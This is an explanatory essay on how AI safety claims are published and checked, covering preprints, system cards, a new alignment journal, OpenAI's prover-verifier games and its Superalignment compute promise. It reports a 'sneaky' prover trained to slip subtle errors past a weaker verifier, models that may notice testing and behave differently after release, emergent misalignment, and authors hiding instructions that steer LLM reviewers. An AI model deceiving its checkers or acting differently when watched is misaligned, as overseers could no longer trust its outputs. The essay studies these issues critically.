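# How AI safety claims in preprints, blog posts and the press are judged

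## How AI safety results are published and who checks them

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how their developers can prevent it. Much of it reaches the public as safety claims, which are published statements about how dangerous a system is or how well its developer controls the risks. A company may report that its new model refuses to help with biological weapons, or that a new filter stops nearly every attempt to trick the model. Lawmakers, customers and journalists rely on these claims. Many come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build and sell the systems they describe and often hold evidence that nobody else can see.

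A medical researcher would normally submit a claim this important to a journal for peer review, in which independent experts examine a paper before the journal accepts it. AI safety claims mostly appear elsewhere. Some appear in preprints, papers that researchers make public before or without peer review, usually in the online repository arXiv. Others appear on company blogs or in system cards, the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that developers publish with their models. A safeguard is any measure against harm from a model, such as a filter, a training method or monitoring.

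Anyone who wants to rely on an AI safety claim needs to know whether the result is sound and whether the method or safeguard runs in the product people use. Peer reviewers can help judge soundness, but they have almost no way to find out what a company runs on its servers.

### What peer reviewers look at

An editor who receives a promising manuscript sends it to a few researchers in the field. These reviewers judge whether the methods can support the conclusions, whether the authors have overlooked earlier work or an obvious control, and whether the caveats are prominent enough. Then they recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. They work from the manuscript and whatever data and code come with it. Few of them rerun the experiments, and they usually cannot if the paper concerns a model that a company has not released.

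Peer review can add safety evidence to a paper, as it did for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek released R1 with a preprint in January 2025, and the journal Nature published a revised version that September, after eight reviewers had assessed the paper. They asked DeepSeek to cut back on language that made the model sound human and to give more detail on the training data. They also objected that the manuscript contained little about safety testing. DeepSeek responded by adding a section on how it had evaluated R1's safety and how the model compared with its rivals. Nature published the reviewers' reports and DeepSeek's replies along with the paper, so readers can see which safety evidence was added at the reviewers' request.

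That is a real gain, but anyone had been able to download R1 since January, so the reviewers' questions about safety came too late to affect the decision to release it.

### From company clearance to the press

Companies review most of their safety results internally before anyone outside can criticize them. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that OpenAI and DeepMind began around 2022 to restrict what their staff could publish, as both turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke anonymously, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts. The former employee said that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a result would look, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get through. In August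 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of highly capable AI and of the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff over what the company published. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Two former employees are a thin basis for judging a whole industry, and companies have respectable reasons to hold work back. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected the 80 safety papers it found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. It points out that some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it helps competitors, and that details of a defence can help people break it. Some researchers also don't want the trouble of writing a paper. Outsiders cannot tell these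 motives apart, because an objection at the clearance stage leaves no public trace, whether it came from a security engineer or a press officer.

A result that gets through may go on a blog. OpenAI runs one for its alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend. *Hello World*, the opening post, compares the blog to a lab notebook and says it is for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". The company promises rigour, and some of this work would otherwise have stayed unpublished. Outsiders can object within minutes of a post going up, but they generally have to do so elsewhere, and the company decides whether to link to the objection or correct the post.

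A preprint is a little more formal. Moderators at arXiv check that a submission is scholarly and in a field the repository covers, but they do not referee it, and it normally goes online within days. arXiv keeps successive versions together, so authors' corrections stay attached to the preprint. Delaney and colleagues posted a corrected version in September 2024 because a fault in their code had wrongly excluded some relevant papers from their count. They noted the error on the first page and left the faulty version in the archive. Critics can respond at once with a preprint of their own, but it usually isn't attached to the original, so readers of the original may not learn that it exists.

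arXiv's computer science section announced on 31 October 2025 that it would accept review articles, which survey a field, and position papers, which argue for a view, only with proof that a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Review at a workshop generally does not count. The moderators said they were enforcing an existing policy because of the large number of such papers, many of them quick to write with a language model. Ordinary research papers can still be posted without peer review, so an essay on why a class of models is dangerous needs prior peer review to appear on arXiv, while a paper reporting test results does not.

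System cards get even less outside screening. A developer typically publishes the card on the day it releases the model, so the public can only object once the model is in use. Some developers let outside organisations test a model before release, but the developer still writes the card and decides whether to amend it later.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the work on the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026). The framework sets the company's rules for testing its most capable models and for the safeguards that each level of risk requires. On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published an essay in which Robinson explained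 why he had resigned. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that, as it "sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take the care he thinks necessary (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot end in disaster.

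An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

In the passages that the press quoted, Robinson criticized the pace and culture of the company that produced the 12 reports, but he did not call any of the reports false. OpenAI's response about security and monitoring only partly addresses his criticism. Another of his points bears more directly on how to read a system card. Newtalk reports him as writing that models are getting better at noticing when somebody is testing them and may behave differently after release. If so, a developer can describe its tests honestly and still mislead readers about the product.

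Researchers also argue over results on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Objections come fastest here, since a critic can reply directly under a post within the hour, and the exchange stays there for later readers. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new publication for research in the field, write that a few papers attract deep scrutiny online while most get no thorough expert review. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must first win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough, according to Transformer.

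Press coverage comes last and reaches the most people. Reporters usually ask the company for a reply, which provides some check, but some stories shorten the reply or leave it out, as happened with Robinson's resignation. Constantin relayed OpenAI's answer to Bloomberg in some detail. The next day The News International reduced it to one sentence about OpenAI continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* included no answer from the company. The description of Robinson's job also changed, from leader of transparency work on the safety team to "ex-OpenAI engineer".

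### Why the field left the journals, and what it lost

The reason researchers give most often is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Some researchers also expect AI to match human abilities within a few years. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that to someone who expects this, writing papers looks like standing around when there is no time left.

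Researchers also go into industry for access to models. Training a leading model takes computing power that no university can pay for, and companies keep the internals of their best systems closed. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced models. Transformer reports that access varies inside companies too, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. But that belief still draws people to employers with their own clearance procedures.

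The quality of reviewing is another concern. Conferences matter more than journals in machine learning, and they have grown quickly. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of six years of research at ten major venues, NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025. ICLR went from 687 to 3,703. Several people have to read each submission, including those rejected, mostly without pay and against a deadline. Some reviewers now use ChatGPT to write their reviews. ICML, another large conference, has condemned this practice and has also forbidden authors to hide instructions in their papers that would prompt a language model to give a favourable review. Some researchers want conferences to go further and set rules for how authors report safety claims.

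In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, were too busy, and did not want to publish there.

Critics worry most about the claim that researchers already know everyone worth talking to. Many AI safety researchers live and work in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where friends, partners and former colleagues work at both the AI companies and the groups that assess them. They also share funders. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, the publication that reported this figure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier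 models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI. Several of METR's researchers came from the leading AI companies.

None of this proves that anyone has biased a result, and the people Transformer interviewed generally thought their colleagues handled these ties in good faith. But people who share assumptions tend to miss the same mistakes, and some academics have made this criticism of research on whether AI models scheme against their developers. An editor's most useful power is to send a paper to a competent outsider, which seldom happens in forum discussion or internal company review.

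Clearance by communications staff may also bias what a company publishes. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If that is accurate, each published paper could be correct while the papers together give too favourable a picture. Journal reviewers could not correct this, because they see only what the company submits.

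### How much goes unreviewed

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. British regulators have relied on safety cases since the 1960s, beginning with nuclear power, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, listed 13 documents on safety cases for advanced AI, drawn from AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and independent research groups. None had been through formal peer review, which the three researchers thought was likely due to the field's short timeframes.

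The list is illustrative, and two of its entries are company safety frameworks, which nobody would submit to a journal. The other 11 are influential, though. The International AI Safety Report, which governments consult, takes its definition of a safety case from two of them. It also cites a more doubtful recommendation, made briefly in one of the preprints, that reviewers consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence had already examined the method and rejected it. They found a more basic fault in a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. The template bases a claim of no risk directly on test evidence, with no argument to connect the two,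 although the purpose of a safety case is to provide that argument.

The three authors come from the older tradition of safety engineering and want AI researchers to adopt its methods, so they are not neutral. Still, a referee from that tradition would have raised objections like these before publication. Instead, they appeared in a separate conference paper, after an international report had already included one of the recommendations.

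Peer review is normal in research on AI safety cases in general, but most of the documents closest to the companies have not been through it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found 40 journal articles, 31 conference papers and 35 preprints, so close to two thirds had appeared in a journal or at a conference. Different selection rules probably explain most of the gap between this count and the one by Feakins and colleagues, who looked at what the leading developers and their close collaborators write and cite. The larger review searched academic databases.

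Less of the research on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, has been peer reviewed. Of 50 papers that *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gathered, 37 were still preprints, 3 were published by laboratories and 10 had appeared in peer-reviewed venues. To account for this, the paper graded the evidence, treating a finding as established when several peer-reviewed papers agreed on it and as provisional when it rested on a single preprint.

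People who write to regulators do not seem to distinguish between preprints and peer-reviewed papers. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed AI rules, counted 4,451 citations of research articles, and 41.9% of them were to work that was still a preprint on the day the comment was submitted. Companies, academics and advocacy groups did not differ in their use of preprints after the study controlled for comment length and repeat commenters. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 401 (43.5%) later came out in a peer-reviewed venue. Earlier research found a rate of up to 66% for computer science preprints, but many of the 921 were recent and more will presumably follow. The study rightly does not treat peer review as a measure of quality, since plenty of sound work is only ever posted on arXiv, but its figures show that regulators often receive research before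 any referee has approved it.

Peer review of a safety result can take months, as the paper on "emergent misalignment" shows. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues posted it as a preprint in February 2025. After they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. The conference ICML accepted the paper, and the team presented it there in July 2025. Nature published an expanded version in January 2026, almost eleven months after the preprint, and by then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as its leading model.

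By June 2025, before the journal's referees had finished, a team at OpenAI had reproduced the effect and was studying its causes inside the model. The Betley team had made this easy by sharing its data. When other researchers can easily test a striking result, replication may well be quicker and more convincing than journal review. Outsiders cannot test a claim about a company's internal safeguard in this way.

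### A journal for alignment research

In 2026 a group of researchers launched the Alignment Journal to combine the speed of preprints with the scrutiny of a good journal. Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run it, and a board of eight senior editors, mostly from universities, decides which papers to accept. Submission was by invitation at first and was due to open to everyone in October. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund pay for the journal, and NTT Research provides in-kind support. One adviser works at OpenAI, and one senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind. The journal will therefore not remove the shared funding and overlapping jobs that critics complain about. It may make reviewing somewhat less insular, because its editors intend to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines.

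The scheme relies mainly on paying reviewers. The founders expect to offer roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and have published a sample pay scale: $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 more for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. An adequate review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The founders regard the scheme as an experiment and say they will change or drop it if it goes wrong. They expect disputes over what counts as excellent. They also expect that many government employees, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, could not accept the money, and these are some of the best-qualified reviewers.

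Most journals use reviews to decide whether to accept a paper but never show readers the reviewers' reservations. The Alignment Journal also plans to print a "reviewer abstract" next to the authors' own, in which a reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and says who would benefit from reading it. The reviewer abstract should also alert readers if the authors have not shared the code or data needed to repeat the work. The founders tried the idea on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, offering reviewers $100 for each abstract, and encountered very little conflict between reviewers and authors.

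The journal publishes no reviewer abstract for a paper it rejects. Authors who cannot accept the reviewer abstract may also withdraw their paper, and then the journal publishes nothing. Since every submission must already be on a preprint server under the authors' names, a weak paper stays public while the reasons for its rejection may stay private. Under the tentative plans, reviewers may post their own comments elsewhere, but they don't have to.

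For claims about particular AI models, the journal's scope matters more than its procedures. The editors want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, a protocol with an analysed guarantee or a precise conceptual argument. They decline certain common kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers, a step that editors call a desk rejection. Their list names:

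- interpretability results (findings about a model's internal workings) that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- evaluations of what a model can do or tends to do, unless a theoretical or conceptual advance comes with them
- papers that present a benchmark or a dataset
- training techniques that lack a principled basis and rest mainly on performance
- attacks and defences that do not engage with theory
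- agenda and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

Much of a typical system card consists of test results. The developer reports capability evaluations, such as how far the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and tendency evaluations, such as how often it deceived its testers. The card also gives benchmark scores and the share of attacks that got past the safeguards. Nearly all of this is about the particular model, as it should be, because that is what readers of a system card want to know about.

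The editors do welcome "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", so they might well accept a paper like the one on emergent misalignment, whose finding holds across several models. Their strictness is defensible, because expert attention is scarce and a score for one model loses its interest when the next model arrives. But a company that reports a 2% failure rate for a new filter would have no reason to send the figure to this journal, and the editors would have no reason to publish it, so somebody with access to the filter would have to check it.

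## OpenAI's prover-verifier games and its promise of computing power for safety

On 17 July 2024 OpenAI announced a training method meant to make a language model's work easier for people to check. The researchers came from the company's Superalignment team, which OpenAI had founded a year earlier to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than humans. Most readers understood OpenAI to have promised 20% of its computing power to that problem when it founded the team. The team no longer existed by the time OpenAI announced the method. OpenAI has published a lot about how the method works but very little about whether any product uses it. Outsiders know even less about what happened to the computing power.

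### A strong model and a weak checker

Language models usually solve a maths problem by writing out steps before the final answer. A developer can improve the answers by rewarding the model for correct final answers, but the steps may become harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school arithmetic. Its solutions grew longer as it worked each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. The researchers describe this as a loss of legibility. A reader can follow a legible solution well enough to spot any mistake in it.

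As a remedy, OpenAI's researchers adapted a game that Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, estimates how likely each one is to be correct. The researchers wanted to know whether solutions that a weak model can check are also easier for people to check.

Ideally, the prover and verifier would together be complete and sound. Completeness means the prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same type could write. Kirchner and colleagues analyze an idealized game in which the verifier commits to its scoring first and the prover then gives its best response. They prove that a stable outcome exists in this game exactly when both properties hold. The proof allows the prover to be any function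 from problems to solutions. Real language models are more limited, and training is not guaranteed to find the stable outcome, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the researchers train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem until it tends to score the correct ones higher. Then they train the prover by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The same model plays both a "helpful" and a "sneaky" role, depending on the prompt. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. In the sneaky prompt, the researchers ask the model to introduce a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid for the user.

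The researchers tried several formulas for the reward. The one that worked best takes a batch of solutions to one problem and subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. The reward then depends on the result:

- If the score is above average and the answer suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky), the reward equals the amount above average.
- If the score is above average and the answer does not suit the role, the reward is minus that amount.
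- If the score is average or below, the reward is −1, whatever the answer.

OpenAI's announcement for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), illustrates the training with a question about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover worked out Shawna's age correctly but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36.

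Suppose the prover wrote the four solutions below and the verifier gave them the scores shown, which are invented and average 1.5. In practice each role produces its own batch, but this example uses the same four solutions for both to show how the role changes the reward.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Above or below average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear steps, answer 45 | 4 | +2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
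| Clear steps, but 5 × 9 = 36 | 3 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Rambling steps, answer 45 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Garbled steps, wrong answer | −1 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gets no more reward for a correct answer with rambling steps than for nonsense, which pushes it towards solutions that the verifier can follow. In the sneaky role, the false multiplication earns a reward, so the prover makes more mistakes of that type. The researchers then add such solutions to the training data for the next verifier, which learns to give them lower scores.

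The sneaky prover now has to make another kind of error. In OpenAI's example from the third round, it made Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 years old and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader who only checks the arithmetic will miss the mistake, which is that Shawna is three times Aliya's age, not five times.

Training worked less well when Kirchner and colleagues tried a simpler reward, which gave a fixed penalty whenever the answer did not suit the prover's role. The helpful and sneaky solutions quickly drifted into different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of checking the maths. The number of training steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed rose consistently from round to round with the better formula, but not with the simpler one.

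### What the experiment found

Kirchner and colleagues used one dataset, a public collection of grade-school maths problems, and added 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT. They gave half of the problems to the prover and half to the verifier. Every problem had a known final answer, or "ground-truth label", which the researchers needed to tell correct solutions from sneaky ones. The published method therefore does not work for questions whose answers nobody knows, which are the ones that would matter most with a model more capable than its supervisors. The researchers hoped that legibility learned on labelled problems would carry over to unlabelled ones, but they did not test this.

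The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computation used for a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The method also worked with somewhat larger verifiers, up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, training became unstable. One prover trained that way began its answer to the question about Shawna's father with a long preamble on "useful naming conventions" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not get harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have made the method work in both cases.

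For the main human test, the researchers asked 75 paid trainers to judge whether solutions were correct in 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. They left out four trainers who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correct answers as on less optimized ones. With the prover-verifier method, people judged the solutions about as accurately as they had before the training, and the model gained half as much performance as it did from training for correctness alone. For example, if training for correctness raised a model's score on a test from 60% to 90%, the legible version would score about 75%.

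"Nearly twice" could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 20% to 40%, with quite different consequences for anyone relying on human checkers. Kirchner and colleagues plot the trainers' accuracy in charts but do not state the percentages in the text. They also left out about a third of the problems in each round because the model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. This makes the comparison fairer, but the error rates do not apply to the whole dataset.

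The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report in the abstract that people became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. The finding comes from an earlier pilot with 10 trainers, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have changed their accuracy. The researchers call the pilot "potentially flawed" in an appendix, but the problem appears in neither the abstract nor OpenAI's announcement.

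The announcement also makes the training sound more conclusive than it was. OpenAI wrote that the rounds stop when the sneaky prover runs out of wrong solutions that the verifier will accept. In the paper, Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers. Two of the three types of attack kept succeeding against the thousandth-size verifier until round 4. After the initial round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier ten times larger. The researchers call these attacks "far from complete" as a test of robustness.

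The main result still looks credible to me as far as it goes, which is arithmetic for schoolchildren under time pressure.

Kirchner and colleagues published their reward formulas, prompts and instructions to trainers, so other researchers can try the method on models they have access to, but they cannot repeat the original runs because OpenAI has not released the GPT-4 models involved.

### Whether OpenAI uses the method

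OpenAI did not say in the announcement that any product used prover-verifier games. The closest it came was near the end, where it wrote that it expects "such methodologies will be instrumental" in building AI systems whose outputs people can verify. OpenAI was expressing a hope for a family of methods, and it named no model or date. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* repeated the hope, saying that the approach could boost confidence in AI systems and expand their use in critical fields.

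A statement of use would be more specific. The developer would say, in writing and with a date, that a named method runs in a named model or product. A stated intent falls short of that, but outsiders can follow it up, which they can't do if the company says nothing. OpenAI does not seem to have published a statement of use for prover-verifier games by December 2026, though a line in one of its many system cards could have escaped notice. OpenAI may have abandoned the method, or it may train every model with some version of it.

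The company was more forthcoming about other methods it announced that summer. On 27 June 2024 it presented CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in ChatGPT's code to help the human trainers who rate that code. OpenAI said it was beginning to build similar models into the rating process, but did not name a released model.

The instruction hierarchy is a method for training a model to put a developer's rules above a user's request, and both above text on a web page, when they conflict. OpenAI researchers had described it in a preprint that April. On 18 July, the day after the prover-verifier announcement, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini and said it was the first model in its API to apply the method. A week later the company described rule-based rewards, in which a model grades answers during training against written rules, such as that a refusal should not lecture the user. OpenAI said it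 had used them since the launch of GPT-4, including in GPT-4o mini.

Later system cards contain more such claims. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that all GPT-5 models feature "safe-completions", its newer approach to training models not to produce disallowed content. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI called the model its first general-purpose one with safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity. Readers still have only OpenAI's word for these claims, but they are specific enough for an outside evaluator to test or a regulator to ask about.

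OpenAI is evidently willing to name safety methods that are in its products, so its silence about prover-verifier games is mild evidence that it does not use them. The evidence is only mild because companies also keep training methods secret from competitors. Before GPT-5 came out, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was relying more and more on a "universal verifier" that automatically rates the quality of a model's answers. The report does not establish a connection with the 2024 paper, despite the similar name. Many training methods use one model to grade another. Prover-verifier games also include a sneaky role and a deliberately weak grader, so a confirmation that OpenAI uses them would have to mention features like these.

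OpenAI's defenders can fairly reply that publishing a research paper is not a promise to deploy its method. Researchers publish ideas so that others can test and improve them, and most ideas in machine learning never reach a product. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their method. A company would also have good reasons not to deploy this version, which gave up half the gain in accuracy and needed a known answer to every training problem. The researchers suggested a possible improvement in which one model reasons freely and a second is trained to turn the result into an explanation that people can check.

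I find this reply convincing as a defence of OpenAI's conduct.

OpenAI did not break a promise about prover-verifier games, because it never made one. But this also means that the paper is not evidence that ChatGPT's answers are easier to check, just as the existence of OpenAI's text watermark does not show that ChatGPT's text is watermarked.

The people most likely to push for the method soon left OpenAI. Kirchner and colleagues credit the project to the "Superalignment Games team" and note that three of the six authors, Jan Leike, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda, did the work while at OpenAI, which implies that they had left by the time the paper came out. By late August 2024, Fortune had also listed Jan Hendrik Kirchner among those who had left.

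### The promise of 20%

Leike had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. They announced the team on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Its goal was to solve the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI within four years. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the same period. Compute is computing power, mostly from the specialized chips that train and run AI models.

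TheSPAN "secured to date" limits the promise to a share of the computing power that OpenAI owned or had arranged to use by July 2023, which a fast-growing company could expect to become a small part of its total. The promise also doesn't specify how much of the 20% should be provided in any one year. On who would get the computing power, Leike and Sutskever called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute".

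Retellings of the promise left out much of this. The South China Morning Post omitted "to date", and a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Leike also used the short version, writing in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

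The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024, and on 17 May Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into the company's wider research. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI reset computing budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than the promised share. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. One source said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%.

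All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they said they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. They agreed that the team was short of computing power, and Leike's public complaint supports them, but they disagreed about the timing. Five said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

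There was a reasonable case for breaking up the team. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reported that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research division instead of keeping them "cloistered". However, he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The reorganization also made the promise of computing power harder to check, because the work no longer fell under a single team's budget.

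### OpenAI's answer to the senators

On 22 July 2024, five days after the prover-verifier announcement, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources to research on AI safety". They asked it to describe the steps it was taking if so, or to give the percentage it was actually dedicating if not.

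The wording of the question favored OpenAI in two ways. The senators asked about "AI safety", although the company had promised computing power for superintelligence alignment, a much smaller field. They also asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

OpenAI answered yes. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". He wrote that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not to one team. Altman said much the same in a post on 1 August, reported by NDTV. He wrote that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

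OpenAI was partly right about its promise, because the 2023 post did not reserve the computing power for the Superalignment team. Kahn's sources could speak only about what that team received. If other groups were using large amounts of computing power on the same problem, OpenAI could have been keeping its promise even if the team received too little.

In July 2023, however, OpenAI had promised the 20% for superintelligence alignment rather than for all safety work. In the same post, it described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Kwon's answer would let OpenAI count that existing work towards the promise. It also replaced the four-year period with an unspecified number of years.

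### How far the readings differ

Suppose the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that the company's total capacity then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800 units. Over four years it would have 1,500 units. These invented figures show how much the promised amount depends on the wording. The first three readings below take possibilities that one of Kahn's sources described and apply them to the July 2023 capacity. The last is what a reader who had heard only "20% of OpenAI's compute" would expect.

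| Reading of the promise | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Total over four years | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the July 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of total capacity every year | 20 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

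The largest total is 15 times the smallest. If the researchers received 3 units in the first year, OpenAI would be far behind on a promise of 20% a year and somewhat behind on a promise of 5% a year, but ahead of schedule if it had always planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year.

What counts as safety also matters. Imagine that OpenAI spent 20 units on safety in the first year: 3 on the Superalignment team, 2 on related research elsewhere and 15 on testing and filtering its current products. Only the first two items, 5 units in total, would have gone to the problem named in the original promise. Yet Altman could truthfully say that 20% of the July 2023 capacity went to safety across the company, even as Kahn's sources truthfully said that the team got far less than 20%.

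A different 20% figure, easily confused with the 2023 promise, appeared in August 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring of the company's models and more alignment research. The next day, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the company's estimate of how much compute the new monitoring adds. An overhead is measured against the other work, so if monitoring adds 20 units of compute to 100, it uses a sixth of the total. That compute is used to monitor present models rather than to research how to control superhuman ones. It could count towards the promise only under the broad reading that OpenAI gave the senators.

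OpenAI could settle most of this with a short set of accounts. It would need to state how much computing power it had secured by 5 July 2023, in a fixed unit such as hours on a particular chip, and how it planned to spread the 20% over the four years. It would also need to list what each safety project used in each quarter, with superintelligence alignment separate from work on current products. The company set computing budgets quarterly, so it probably has most of these records. Someone outside the company would have to check the list against the underlying logs. The assessors OpenAI admitted in November 2026 may not do this, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, and doesn't mention past computing budgets.

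As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published such accounts. The four years run until July 2027, so if the company always meant to deliver most of the computing power at the end, it still has seven months to do so.

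## OpenAI's watermark for ChatGPT text

OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT's text but left it unused for years. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers cannot notice but anyone with a secret key can test for. Schools could use watermarks to find essays copied from a chatbot, and social networks could use them to find mass-produced propaganda. In August 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it had built the watermark and had not released it, but it published no evidence of how well the method worked.

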